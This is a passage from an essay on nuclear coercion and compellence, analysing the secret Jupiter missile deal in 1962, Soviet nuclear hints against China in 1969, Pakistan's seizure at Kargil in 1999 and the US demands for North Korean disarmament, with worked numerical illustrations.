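A side deal is a concession, often secret, that the coercing state grants to make compliance bearable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying would do Khrushchev 12 units of harm, including harm from later demands, while he expects only 10 units of extra harm from refusing, so he refuses. If Kennedy also offers to withdraw the Jupiter missiles, which is worth 4 units to Khrushchev, the net harm from complying falls to 8 and he accepts.

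But suppose Kennedy would lose 11 from an open trade, 10 of it through damage to NATO and his own standing, and gain only 5 from a settlement. He won't offer the trade. If he removes the Jupiters secretly, he loses only 1. Khrushchev can no longer be certain that they will be removed, so if he puts the chance at 75 percent, the promise is worth 3 to him. That reduces his loss to 9, and both sides still accept. Secrecy makes the concession worth less to the side that receives it, but it can reduce the giver's loss by much more.

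The Jupiters suited this kind of deal because they were obsolete and vulnerable. Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explain that Washington could present their removal as a modernisation, with Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean replacing them. Only nine American officials knew of the deal.

### A promise that Khrushchev could not enforce

Khrushchev had to comply first and wait months for his side of the private bargain. On 28 October, he tried to get the bargain in writing by setting it out in a letter to the president. Robert Kennedy returned the letter. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), Kennedy told Dobrynin that such a document could do "irreparable harm to my political career" if it came out. Dobrynin reported on 30 October that the president confirmed the understanding on Turkey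 but would not mention any connection with Cuba (*Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, 1962).

This left Khrushchev with very little he could enforce. If Kennedy had broken the promise, Khrushchev could have made it public, but Washington would have denied it and he had no signed document. He did have some hold over the Kennedys, because Robert Kennedy had just told the Soviet ambassador how much the story could hurt him. If the president had died that winter, his successor would have been Lyndon Johnson, who did not know about the promise.

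Keeping the promise without explaining it was also hard. Italy also had Jupiters, and the administration wanted to remove both countries' missiles. Burr and Nuti report that the Turkish defence minister told McNamara that withdrawal would leave his country in a condition of "aloneness". Washington offered Turkey earlier delivery of fighter-bombers, provided it was clearly going to agree. In Rome, almost everyone Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, spoke to suspected a deal, partly because the removals had to start by 1 April. McNamara and Rusk told Congress there had been no deal, and some senators did not believe them. The US Air Force dismantled the missiles in April 1963. According to the National Security Archive (2023), its leaders did not know about the agreement either.

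### The lesson that others learned

Kennedy began spreading a false account within hours of Khrushchev's broadcast. The National Security Archive describes how he misled three former presidents about Turkey and helped with a magazine article that appeared that December. The article quoted Secretary of State Dean Rusk as saying, "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked." It also accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting "a Munich" because he had favoured trading bases. Kennedy had pencilled in that accusation himself, although he had made much the same trade.

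Robert Kennedy's diary recorded the bargain, but Theodore Sorensen, a former White House aide, cut those passages before the diary appeared as *Thirteen Days* in 1969. The full story came out only in the late 1980s. The Kennedy Library began releasing transcripts of the president's secret tapes in 1987, and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, described the cover-up in a book the next year. In 1989, Dobrynin gave details of his meeting with Robert Kennedy, and Sorensen admitted at a Moscow conference what he had cut. Dobrynin's own cables became available after the Soviet Union collapsed.

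Until then, anyone studying the crisis had good reason to conclude that Khrushchev had given way to American firmness in return for a vague promise. Officials could easily overrate what threats alone would achieve and see no need to offer a rival anything it valued. President Johnson knew only the false account when he began a sustained bombing campaign in 1965 to compel North Vietnam to stop supporting the war in the South. There is no way to know whether learning of the secret concession over Cuba would have changed his mind.

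## China and the Soviet Union, 1969: hinting at a strike on a small arsenal

On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed, and killed more than thirty men. China had tested its first atomic bomb less than five years earlier and had only a handful of missiles that could carry one. Over the next six months, Soviet officials hinted more and more openly that they might destroy China's nuclear sites, and in October China began the border talks it had refused in the spring. Unlike Khrushchev, who could withdraw his missiles from Cuba without weakening his forces at home, the Chinese leader Mao Zedong faced a threat to nearly all his nuclear weapons.

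Drawing on Chinese memoirs, Soviet sources and American records, Gerson (2010) concludes in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao meant the ambush to deter the Soviets. Soviet forces on the border had been growing, and in 1968 Moscow had invaded Czechoslovakia, a fellow communist state. Mao expected one sharp blow to make the Soviets more careful. Instead, they saw a government reckless enough to attack a far stronger power, and on 15 March they struck back with tanks, aircraft and about 10,000 artillery rounds.

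### Threats that Moscow kept denying

Moscow then wanted talks but did not want to look weak by asking for them. On 21 March, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao. The Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Beijing ignored a formal proposal for talks that month and answered another in April by advising Moscow to calm down. In May, Beijing agreed to negotiate only if the Soviets first admitted that the nineteenth-century border treaties were "unequal", which they had refused to do in 1964.

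The Soviet Union began its nuclear hints on the radio and in newspapers. A Mandarin broadcast on 15 March said that Soviet rockets had practically unlimited range and that China had nothing to match them. When Western newspapers reported this as a nuclear threat, Moscow denied making one, and it kept hinting and denying for the rest of the year. Like the vagueness of Khrushchev's Berlin note, the denials made it easier for Moscow to drop the threat and for China to ignore it. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told Mao in April that the Soviets were putting on "an empty show of strength".

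Over the summer, the Soviets backed their words with military moves. Bomber units moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. A former deputy commander of the Soviet missile forces took charge of the Far Eastern Military District. On 13 August, Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers near the border with Kazakhstan. The attack surprised Mao, who could not explain it as revenge for a recent Chinese ambush.

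Soviet officials also began asking foreigners how they would react to a strike. Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman of the State Department on 18 August and asked him "point blank" what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations, according to the American record published by the National Security Archive. Moscow put similar questions to foreign communist parties. On 27 August, CIA director Richard Helms told reporters about the Soviet approaches to Eastern European governments, but not about the lunch in Washington. Beijing responded at once with orders to dig air-raid shelters, plan the evacuation of cities and mobilise the border provinces.

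Gerson thinks the questions persuaded Beijing where the broadcasts had failed, because a government would seem unlikely to discuss such an attack with others unless it was serious. Chinese leaders may well have reasoned this way, but the questions are weak evidence of what Moscow intended. A question over lunch did not commit the Soviet government to anything, and Gerson found no evidence that its leaders ever came close to ordering a nuclear strike.

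American officials also disagreed about what the question meant. Secretary of State William Rogers told President Nixon that it was probably a curiosity and that the chance of a Soviet strike was well below 50 percent. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought the Soviets would not ask such a thing lightly. He later suspected them of trying to make Beijing believe that Washington quietly accepted a strike. If that was the plan, it worked, because Mao and Zhou took American silence to mean that Washington supported Moscow.

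### What Moscow got and what it did not

In September, Kosygin went to Hanoi for the funeral of Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, and asked the Vietnamese to pass on to the Chinese a proposal to meet. He was already on his way home when Beijing agreed, so he turned back and met Zhou at Beijing airport on 11 September. By the time formal talks opened on 20 October, Beijing had dropped its demand about the unequal treaties. According to the National Security Archive, a CIA report concluded that China had "flinched" under Soviet pressure.

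Moscow got its talks, and the fighting on the border died down. China's negotiators complained that the Soviet atomic bomb was hanging over the table, but they did not give Moscow the border it wanted. The CIA expected the two sides to do little more than agree to disagree, and the negotiations went on for decades. Under the 1991 border treaty, Zhenbao belongs to China.

Gerson calls China's agreement to talk a rare success for nuclear compellence, and the timing supports him. But the demand was small, because China could attend a meeting without giving up territory and could then prolong the talks, as the Western powers did over Berlin. In the inequality for compliance, *c*, the cost of complying, was therefore low. It would have been much higher if the Soviet Union had demanded that China give up its nuclear weapons, as Washington has demanded of North Korea.

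Beijing may have been moving towards talks anyway. On 22 March, Mao had told Zhou to prepare for negotiations immediately. That summer, a Pakistani official told Kissinger that Zhou was ready to make some concessions on the border. China was also under conventional military pressure. According to the Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), the Soviet Union had doubled its conventional forces near the border in three years. The nuclear threats seem to have hurried China's decision to negotiate but may not have changed it.

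Advocates of American nuclear superiority cite 1969 as evidence that a larger arsenal gives a state leverage. But *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) draws on this crisis and three others to argue that the leaders responsible for nuclear decisions found superiority irrelevant at best and dangerous at worst. That seems too strong for 1969, when the Soviet arsenal frightened China's leaders and their fear gave Moscow some influence over them.

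A strike was still unattractive to Moscow. Soviet specialists mostly discounted China's missiles, but they dreaded its army. Zhou told Kosygin that if the Soviet Union destroyed the nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and fight to the end, and Soviet leaders feared that millions of Chinese soldiers would cross the border. The CIA thought a conventional air strike would suit Moscow better than a nuclear one, but even then Soviet planners could not be sure of destroying every weapon that China could deliver. In 2010, a Chinese magazine claimed that Nixon had stopped the attack by threatening nuclear reprisals on more than 130 Soviet cities and bases, but Gerson found nothing in the available archives to support this. American officials had wanted to stay neutral, though Kissinger hoped to lean towards China.

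### More frightened after agreeing

China's leaders remained alarmed after agreeing to talk. Before the airport meeting, many of them feared that Kosygin's plane would carry commandos, a trick the Soviets had used in Czechoslovakia. Afterwards, they noticed from the minutes that he had never explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike. They also learned that no senior official had met him when he got home, and they wondered whether he spoke for his government.

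On 16 September, the *London Evening News* printed an article by Victor Louis, a Soviet citizen with close KGB connections. He wrote that Soviet rockets were ready to hit China's nuclear facilities and that the world would learn of an attack only afterwards. Mao and his defence minister, Lin Biao, decided that the talks might be cover for a surprise attack, like Japan's diplomacy before Pearl Harbor.

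China's leaders expected the attack on 1 October, the national holiday. Lin ordered the army to its highest readiness and had obstacles put on runways. He also proposed draining a reservoir near Beijing so that the Soviets could not flood the area by bombing its dam, but dropped the idea when Zhou pointed out that this would flood the villages downstream. When the holiday passed quietly, the leaders took it as a sign that the attack was still coming. They then expected it on 19 October, the day before the talks, when a plane carrying the Soviet negotiators was due to arrive.

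Mao worried that a single bomb on Beijing could kill most of the leadership. He went to Wuhan, Lin went to Suzhou, and others moved into bunkers west of the capital. On 18 October, without asking Mao, Lin ordered the missile forces to prepare for launch, the only such alert Gerson found in China's history. The order included a type of missile that was not yet in service, so Lin apparently didn't know exactly what he was putting on alert. But he insisted that only Mao could approve a launch. One of Lin's aides warned that a single shot could start a world war. Lin stayed up until the Soviet plane had landed.

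Moscow had wanted to raise *p*, China's estimate of the chance of an attack if it refused to talk, but it also raised *q*, China's estimate of the chance of an attack even if it agreed. A threat to an arsenal is especially likely to raise *q*, because an attacker planning to destroy weapons by surprise would want the other side to relax first. China's leaders could therefore read each friendly gesture as part of the plan. Kosygin might have helped by explicitly ruling out a strike, but China's leaders might not have believed him after hearing hints of one all summer. They concluded that the worst was over only after a quiet winter.

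### Why a frightened government might fire first

A government that thinks it is about to lose its nuclear weapons can hide them, let more people fire them, or use them while it still can. Each choice makes some sense to that government but adds to the danger for everyone.

Dispersing the missiles is the most natural response to such a threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country keeps ten missiles at known bases and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is 35 percent. If moving the missiles cuts the chance for each one to 70 percent, the chance of destroying all ten drops to about 3 percent. But missiles leaving their bases look much the same whether their owner is hiding them or getting ready to fire. Soviet leaders had never seriously planned the attack they hinted at, but Gerson warns that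 Moscow could have detected Lin's alert, mistaken it for preparations to launch and struck first.

Leaders who expect to die in a first strike also have a reason to let others launch without them, though Lin did not go that far. When commanders hold the weapons, a misunderstanding can bring them close to nuclear use. Preble and Ruiz describe how, off Cuba in 1962, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 took American depth charges for the start of a war and ordered his crew to launch its nuclear torpedo. He needed the consent of Vasili Arkhipov, a more senior officer who happened to be on B-59 rather than one of the three other submarines in the group, and Arkhipov refused.

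Firing first is much harder to justify. Suppose a war does 100 units of damage to a country if it fires first, and 125 if the enemy strikes first and destroys its weapons. Waiting is the better choice unless the leaders put the chance of an attack above 80 percent. Lin may have been that sure of an attack in October, and he was wrong. China still did not fire. Its leaders had promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and its few missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. A government with more weapons and a better chance of limiting the damage to itself might be more tempted to fire first.

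### When nobody means to threaten the arsenal

In 1969, the Soviets meant to make China fear for its nuclear forces. Barry Posen, an American political scientist, argued in the 1980s that a state could create the same fear by accident in a conventional war, and he worried that NATO's plans might do so. If Western navies hunted Soviet submarines in northern waters, they might sink some that carried nuclear missiles. If Western aircraft knocked out radars to reach targets in Eastern Europe, they might also blind the Soviet Union to a nuclear attack. Western commanders would consider these ordinary operations, but Soviet leaders, relying on poor wartime information, might mistake them for the start of an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union.

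Caitlin Talmadge applied this argument to a war between the United States and China in 2017. American forces would have good military reasons to attack Chinese submarines, air defences, missile bases and command posts, some of which also protect or control nuclear weapons. Talmadge thought that Chinese leaders might come to see limited nuclear use as their least bad option, even if much of their arsenal was still intact, because they would judge American intentions by the most threatening actions they saw.

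Her critics think China would be slower to escalate. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, who studied Chinese military writings and interviewed Chinese experts, found that Chinese strategists doubt anyone could keep a nuclear war limited, which gives them a strong reason not to start one. But they also found these strategists so confident of avoiding nuclear war that they might miss the warning signs. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar, thought the risk of accidental escalation was very low, because he expected enough Chinese weapons to survive conventional attacks and central control to stay tight enough to prevent an unauthorised launch.

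In 1969, Chinese leaders expected an attack three times in about six weeks on thin evidence, which supports Talmadge's concern about how they would read American intentions. But even then, Lin reserved the decision to launch for Mao, as Wu would expect. The comparison is loose because the Soviet Union was not bombing anything near China's missiles in 1969.

A state that wants to coerce a nuclear rival by conventional means therefore has to leave some useful targets alone. *Threading the Needle* points out that this restraint makes victory harder, and that the rival can exploit it by adopting a nuclear posture that makes early escalation more likely, to force the attacker to hold back even more.

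### Would it work on a stronger arsenal?

China was about as weak as a nuclear power can be. The CIA credited it with fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a few bombers, all vulnerable to a first strike, and Mao had said in 1968 that China could not really count as a nuclear country. A rival with submarines at sea and missiles on trucks would be much better placed to ignore hints of a strike, as Zhou did in April. To be taken seriously, the coercer would have to show that it could find those forces, which would give the rival a strong reason to move them, build more or keep them closer to firing.

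Historians are also still revising their accounts of the crisis. Logan and Torigian (2024), in *The 1969 Nuclear Crisis*, announced a re-examination based on hundreds of newly available sources, with particular attention to psychology and to struggles among the leaders on each side. Much of what is known about Lin's behaviour comes from the memoirs of people around him, and new records could change historians' view of how much of the panic was his alone.

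Moscow's pressure probably gave Beijing another reason to turn to Washington. The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement* finds the first signs of a change in the autumn of 1968, before the border clashes, so the threats did not start that change. But by September 1969, senior Chinese marshals were urging Mao to use the Americans against the Soviets, and Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. A rival that fears American AI could expose its nuclear forces, as some Chinese analysts now do, would have a similar reason to look for allies as well as to hide those forces better.

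## Kargil, 1999: seizing ground and leaving the rival to escalate

In early 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and occupied mountain posts that Indian troops had left for the winter. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons less than a year before. Pakistan took the posts in secret, without first demanding them or threatening India. This tactic is known as a fait accompli, in which a state takes something quickly and leaves the other side to accept the loss or escalate. India chose to fight for the posts, and Pakistan withdrew its remaining troops in July.

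Both armies normally left their highest posts in winter. According to *Pakistan's motivations and calculations for the Kargil conflict* (2009), Pakistan's planners wanted to seize as much of this empty ground as possible and threaten National Highway 1A, the road from Srinagar to Leh that India used to supply its troops in Ladakh and on the Siachen glacier. The soldiers came from Pakistan's Northern Light Infantry, but Pakistan claimed they were mujahideen, militants fighting on their own account.

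Estimates of the force differ widely. The same chapter describes a plan for hundreds of infiltrators, while an Indian account on Magzter, a digital newsstand, counts well over 4,000 in 196 posts, some of them 14 kilometres inside Indian-held territory. India was slow to find the intruders. According to Ganguly and Warren (2025), Indian commanders realised how firmly they had dug in only after a patrol sent to investigate disappeared.

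### What the planners expected of India

Tellis, Fair and Medby (2001) interviewed Indian and Pakistani officers, officials and politicians for *Limited Conflicts Under the Nuclear Umbrella*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They list several likely Pakistani motives, including revenge for the defeat in 1971, a wish to revive the insurgency in Kashmir, and the hope that nuclear weapons would now make lasting gains possible there.

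*Kargil Conflict and Pakistan Air Force* (2009), by the retired Pakistani air force officer Kaiser Tufail, describes an army briefing on the operation. The corps commander, Lieutenant General Mahmood Ahmed, said that a "protective manoeuvre" had begun two days earlier. He seemed sure that India had no good way to respond near Kargil and that nuclear weapons ruled out an attack on Pakistan elsewhere. Tufail couldn't tell whether the planners had considered Indian diplomacy. On the way out, one of his colleagues joked that the operation would end in either a court martial or martial law, and that October the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, overthrew the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif.

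The planners had a precedent for expecting to keep the ground they seized. Indian troops had occupied heights around the Siachen glacier in 1984, and Pakistan had never managed to dislodge them. Tellis and colleagues found that Pakistani officials saw little difference between that operation and their own. But the two countries had agreed on the line near Kargil in 1972, while they had never marked one across the glacier. Pakistani guns above the highway also threatened Indian troops well beyond the captured posts.

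The army also kept the plan secret from people who might have objected. Retired officers told the RAND researchers that they weren't surprised by India's fast and forceful response, but were surprised that the planners hadn't expected it. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that states often seize small areas to be seen seizing them, and that officers trying to advance their careers are frequently behind these seizures. Nobody has shown that career ambition was the motive at Kargil, but a secret plan by a few generals would suit ambitious officers.

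### Acting once and then holding

The political scientist Daniel Altman compares a fait accompli to snatching a wallet and betting that the owner won't give chase. It resembles brute force because the owner has no say, but differs because he can still give chase.

Once a state has seized territory, it has the advantage because it only has to stay there. Unlike Khrushchev over Berlin, it has no deadline to enforce. The victim must now make it leave, and so faces all the difficulties of compellence. In Schelling's terms, the victim also has the last clear chance to avoid a collision, because nothing more will happen unless it attacks.

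Schelling found the same idea in Xenophon, the Greek commander and writer. When Xenophon wanted to discourage an attack, he placed his men with their backs to a ravine they couldn't cross, so that only the enemy could retreat. When he had to take a hill, he left its defenders a way out. A state that seizes ground needs to appear unable to retreat, and its victim can try to leave it a way out.

States have gained territory far more often by seizing it than by demanding it. In *By fait accompli, not coercion*, Altman counted 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 publicly declared threats that led a state to hand over territory. The 112 include 28 attempts by victims to retake their land immediately, which leaves 84 separate cases, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). The gap has widened, from 30 land grabs and 11 coerced surrenders before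 1945 to 82 and two from 1945 onwards.

These counts do not show that a threat is less likely to succeed than a seizure, because Altman did not count the threats that failed. The counts also leave out threats made in private, and a government that expects a threat to fail may not make one. The comparison also covers only territory. A state that wants another government to stop supporting insurgents or end a weapons programme can't simply take what it wants and still has to make a demand.

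### How India fought without crossing the Line

India started flying reconnaissance and moving troops in May, and its aircraft then attacked the posts, its first use of air power against Pakistan in nearly thirty years. But the government ordered its forces to stay on the Indian side of the Line of Control, so they had to attack uphill against dug-in troops. Crossing the Line might have let them cut the Pakistani supply routes from behind.

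That order undid much of the Pakistani plan, which relied on India having only dangerous ways to respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that India loses 10 points if it gives up the heights and expects to lose another 5 to later seizures if it lets this one stand, for a total of 15. In a nuclear war it would lose 1,000. If it attacked across the Line, it would lose 5 in ordinary fighting and run a 2 percent risk of nuclear war, which adds an expected loss of 20. That total of 25 is more than 15, so India would do better to accept the seizure. Fighting only on its own side is harder, and India would lose 8, but if the risk of nuclear war is 0.3 percent, that adds only 3. The total is then 11, so India does better to fight.

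The value of what Pakistan seized also mattered. If Pakistan had taken only a few minor posts, worth 2 to India, and India had expected to lose only another 3 later, India would have had 5 at stake, too little to justify even 11 in total losses. By threatening the highway, Pakistan gave India a reason to accept heavy losses. Because Pakistan had seized the ground despite promising to work for peace in the Lahore Declaration, which it signed with India in February, Indian leaders had little reason to believe that it would stop at Kargil.

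The fighting was slow at first. Indian pilots had trained little for such altitudes, where weapons behaved differently and targets were hard to see, according to a 2012 Carnegie Endowment summary of Benjamin Lambeth's research. Within a few weeks they adapted by using better navigation and targeting on their Mirage 2000s. They also set off avalanches and rockslides to block supply lines. According to the summary, the pilots forced a Pakistani retreat, but the infantry who climbed the ridges surely deserve much of the credit, and the last Pakistani troops left after a political decision.

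Pakistan denied that its soldiers were there, which made the ground harder to hold. It could hardly send its air force to protect them without contradicting that denial, and besieged posts fell without reinforcements. According to *The Kargil Conflict*, each side suffered more than 1,000 casualties in two months of fighting, and no territory changed hands in the end.

### Washington and the way out

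Pakistan had expected outside powers to stay neutral or to press India for talks on Kashmir. American officials first told Pakistan privately to withdraw, then said so in public, and in mid-June President Clinton telephoned both leaders. The G-8 group of leading industrial countries issued a statement on 21 June that Pakistanis read as blaming Pakistan. China, Pakistan's closest partner, advised it to stay calm and settle the matter peacefully.

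Tellis and colleagues think this isolation, along with other military and political worries, probably led Pakistan to withdraw. They also conclude that India gained a great deal internationally by staying on its own side of the Line. If Indian troops had crossed, Pakistan could have presented itself as the victim of an invasion, and foreign governments might have pressed both sides to stop where they were, which would have left Pakistan holding the heights.

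Sharif asked Clinton to stop the fighting and help settle the Kashmir dispute. According to Firstpost, Clinton said he would help only if Pakistan withdrew. The two met in Washington on 4 July. Bruce Riedel, a Clinton aide who was there, recalled that Sharif "wanted desperately" to find a way to leave "with some cover", according to Dawn's *N-missiles had been readied for launch*.

Sharif got very little political cover for retreating. Clinton (1999), in *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan*, agreed on "concrete steps" to restore the Line of Control and promised to take a "personal interest" in talks between India and Pakistan once that was done. Khrushchev had got much more over Cuba, but Sharif was giving up only ground that Pakistan had held for a few months and officially had never occupied. India had also made retreat a little easier for him. Early in the crisis,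 its press portrayed him as the dupe of his own army, which let Delhi keep treating his civilian government as a possible partner.

Dawn also reports a claim that Clinton told Sharif the Pakistani military had prepared nuclear missiles for launch. The claim comes from the American side and is hard to check. If the military did prepare them, it did not help Pakistan keep the heights. The danger of nuclear war did bring Washington into the crisis, as some Pakistanis had hoped, but Washington used its influence to restore the Line. The crisis also changed American policy beyond that summer. Riedel, in *How the 1999 Kargil conflict redefined US-India ties*, credits it with preparing the way for Clinton's visit to India in 2000, the first by an American president in more than twenty years.

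### India tries a threat, 2001 to 2002

Many Pakistani officials told the RAND researchers that another Kargil would be a mistake, but still considered militant violence a legitimate way to pressure India. On 13 December 2001, gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed two Pakistan-based militant groups and sent about half a million troops to the border. It demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty wanted men and stop militants from crossing into Kashmir. The journalist Praveen Swami, in a chapter of *The India-Pakistan Military Standoff* (2011), calls what followed a "near-war".

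India was now making the demands, and it faced the difficulties that Pakistan had avoided in 1999 by acting first. Its army took about three weeks to get into position. On 12 January 2002, with Indian troops in place, Musharraf banned both groups and promised that nobody would use Pakistani soil for terrorism. India then had to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed state that had just said it would comply, and it waited. In May, gunmen killed about thirty people at an army camp in Jammu. War again looked close, and Musharraf promised the Americans that he would end the infiltration for good. India began sending its troops home in October, although Pakistan had not handed over the twenty men.

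The threat had some effect, since Musharraf made public promises that he probably would not have made otherwise. But India could not reliably tell whether he was keeping them, and it could not leave half a million men on the border for years to find out. At Kargil, by contrast, the Indian army could see whether Pakistani troops were still on a ridge and remove them if they were.

Indian officers blamed the slow mobilisation and worked on a plan known as Cold Start, in which smaller forces would attack within days and take a shallow strip of Pakistani territory before outsiders could intervene. India would have relied on a fait accompli of its own. Pakistan responded by developing short-range nuclear weapons to use against such an attack.

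### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. Ganguly and Warren attribute the attack to five members of The Resistance Front, a militant group. India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir on 7 May. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and the two sides exchanged strikes until a ceasefire on 10 May.

India hit targets deep inside Pakistan, which it had avoided doing in 1999, and neither side used nuclear weapons. The corps commander's assumption that nuclear weapons ruled out an Indian response elsewhere now looks much weaker than it did then. But the missile strikes took no territory, so when the firing stopped, neither army held a new position that the other had to accept or attack. India still wanted Pakistan to stop supporting militants.

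Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that Cold Start is obsolete because Pakistan can now inflict such heavy conventional losses in the opening hours of a conflict, citing its J-10C fighters, long-range PL-15 missiles and radar aircraft. This claim goes further than the evidence, because India did not attempt a ground attack in 2025. But the air fighting suggests that a state trying to seize a strip of land quickly might lose many aircraft before reaching it. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026) describes the 2025 conflict as the latest in a series going back to 1947.

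### When a seizure works and when it starts a war

Seizing ground puts the burden of escalation on the victim only if the victim has no tolerable way to take it back. Nuclear weapons make some responses more dangerous, but they do little to help the seizer if the victim can retake the ground with troops already nearby. Pakistan might have done better by seizing ground that India could reach only by crossing the Line of Control.

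A state that seizes land also has to guess how much it can take before the victim fights. Russia took Crimea in 2014 with hardly a shot fired, but according to The National Interest, Ukraine would almost certainly have fought if Russia had tried to take Kyiv. Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, guessed wrong when it seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, and the two countries went to war. Such miscalculations started many of the wars after 1945, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), which introduces Altman's book on 175 attempts at conquest since 1918.

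This limits how much a state can hope to gain. War on the Rocks objects to calling a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or a Russian invasion of the Baltic states a fait accompli, since most such scenarios involve conquering a whole state. An invader might still hope to finish before the United States could intervene, but it could hardly expect the invaded country to accept the loss.

Seizing territory is safest when the ground is empty, because the seizer can take it without killing anyone. In slides for NSI (2018), an American research company, Altman warns that a state able to deter an open attack may still fail to deter a small grab. He thinks tripwires like the one in West Berlin are often the best protection. But they can provoke a rival, and putting them in place can itself be a fait accompli. India has kept troops on many of the heights above Kargil through the winter since 1999. The posts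 are expensive to supply and miserable to live in, but Pakistan could no longer take them without a fight.

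## North Korea since 2017: demanding that a state give up its arsenal

The United States has had to ask North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons because trying to take them by force, as India retook the heights at Kargil, could kill a great many South Koreans. North Korea could retaliate with any nuclear weapons the attack missed, or with surviving artillery within range of Seoul. In 2017, President Donald Trump demanded that the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, give up his entire nuclear arsenal. According to Mint's *How Kim Jong Un gets away with building nukes and ghosting Trump*, Kim had 20 to 30 warheads when he last met Trump in 2019 and about 60 by November 2026. By then, American officials were discussing a statement that would not call for dismantling them.

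Earlier presidents had also tried to end North Korea's nuclear programme. A 1994 agreement froze its plutonium production in return for aid, sanctions relief and two reactors, but the agreement collapsed in the early 2000s after Washington discovered a secret uranium programme. Washington then demanded "complete, verifiable and irreversible dismantlement". Former negotiators recalled telling the North Koreans that denuclearisation would make everything possible and that nothing was possible without it.

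On 1 January 2017, Kim announced that he was preparing to test his first missile able to reach the United States. Trump replied, "It won't happen!" but named no penalty. Kim tested the missile that July, and North Korea carried out its sixth nuclear test in September. Trump threatened "fire and fury", and the United Nations Security Council banned North Korean exports of coal, seafood and textiles and limited the country's oil imports.

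Kim halted his long-range tests before meeting Trump in Singapore in June 2018. In their joint statement, Trump promised unspecified security guarantees, and Kim reaffirmed a commitment to work towards the complete denuclearisation of "the Korean Peninsula". Both leaders could sign because this demand was so vague. Washington took it to mean North Korea's weapons, while Pyongyang had long argued that it also covered American nuclear protection of South Korea.

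### What each side wanted at Hanoi

The two leaders met again in Hanoi in February 2019. Ri Yong Ho, the North Korean foreign minister, described the offer in People's Army Newspaper's *DPRK foreign minister holds press conference*. North Korea would permanently dismantle all the plutonium and uranium production facilities at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, while American experts watched. In return, it wanted relief from five sets of UN sanctions, imposed in 2016 and 2017, that hurt its civilian economy. It also offered to end long-range rocket tests permanently, according to The Washington Times (2019).

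Trump told reporters he had to walk away because Kim wanted the sanctions lifted "in their entirety". But a State Department official said Trump had challenged Kim to "go all in", according to the Arms Control Association's *Hanoi Summit Ends Abruptly* (2019), which suggests that Trump asked for more than Yongbyon. Ri said the Americans had insisted on one further measure, which may have been the disclosure of a second uranium enrichment plant, which Trump mentioned afterwards. Another possible sticking point was whether and when North Korea would declare all its warheads, nuclear material and sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The February 2019 Trump-Kim Hanoi Summit*.

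Trump and Ri may both have been roughly right about the sanctions. Ri asked for only some of them to be lifted, but those included the export bans, which probably did most of the economic damage. Lifting them would have removed most of Washington's leverage while Kim kept his warheads and any plants outside Yongbyon. The Americans also had reason to fear making a concession they couldn't easily reverse, because Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution restoring the sanctions.

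Ri called the offer the biggest step North Korea could take given the level of confidence between the two countries at the time, according to The World and Vietnam Report's *DPRK foreign minister holds press conference*. Kim had been so sure of a deal that he brought a television crew to film it. After the talks failed, he resumed testing short-range missiles.

### Giving up the means of refusing

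Kim could have closed Yongbyon and still refused whatever Washington asked for next, because he would have kept his warheads. Giving those up would have left him with little means of refusing further demands. Khrushchev never faced that choice over Cuba. Stalin faced something like it in the Baruch Plan, but he did not yet have a bomb.

In the inequality for compliance, *p* is the chance of harm if the target refuses, and *q* is the chance of harm if it complies. Usually *p* is larger, so a coercer can make compliance more attractive by threatening more harm. But an arsenal protects its owner from attack, so giving it up may push *q* above *p*, in which case threatening more harm would make compliance less attractive.

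Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American attack would do Kim 1,000 units of harm, and that he puts the chance of one at 5 percent if he keeps his nuclear weapons and 10 percent if he gives them up. His expected harm is then 50 if he refuses and 100 if he complies, even before he counts the loss of face or later demands. If Washington doubles the harm it threatens, those figures become 100 and 200, and he has even more reason to keep the weapons.

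Sanctions work differently because they can end when Kim complies. If he loses 30 from sanctions, his total loss from refusing is 80, which is still less than 100. But the same 30 might be enough to get him to close Yongbyon, since that would leave his warheads in place and the chance of an attack about the same. That may be why he offered to close Yongbyon and nothing more.

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It gave them up around 1990, when the fighting on its borders was ending and the apartheid government was preparing to share power. Its leaders thought they needed the weapons less, so their decision was very different from disarming because an enemy is threatening to attack.

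### Libya, and then Iran

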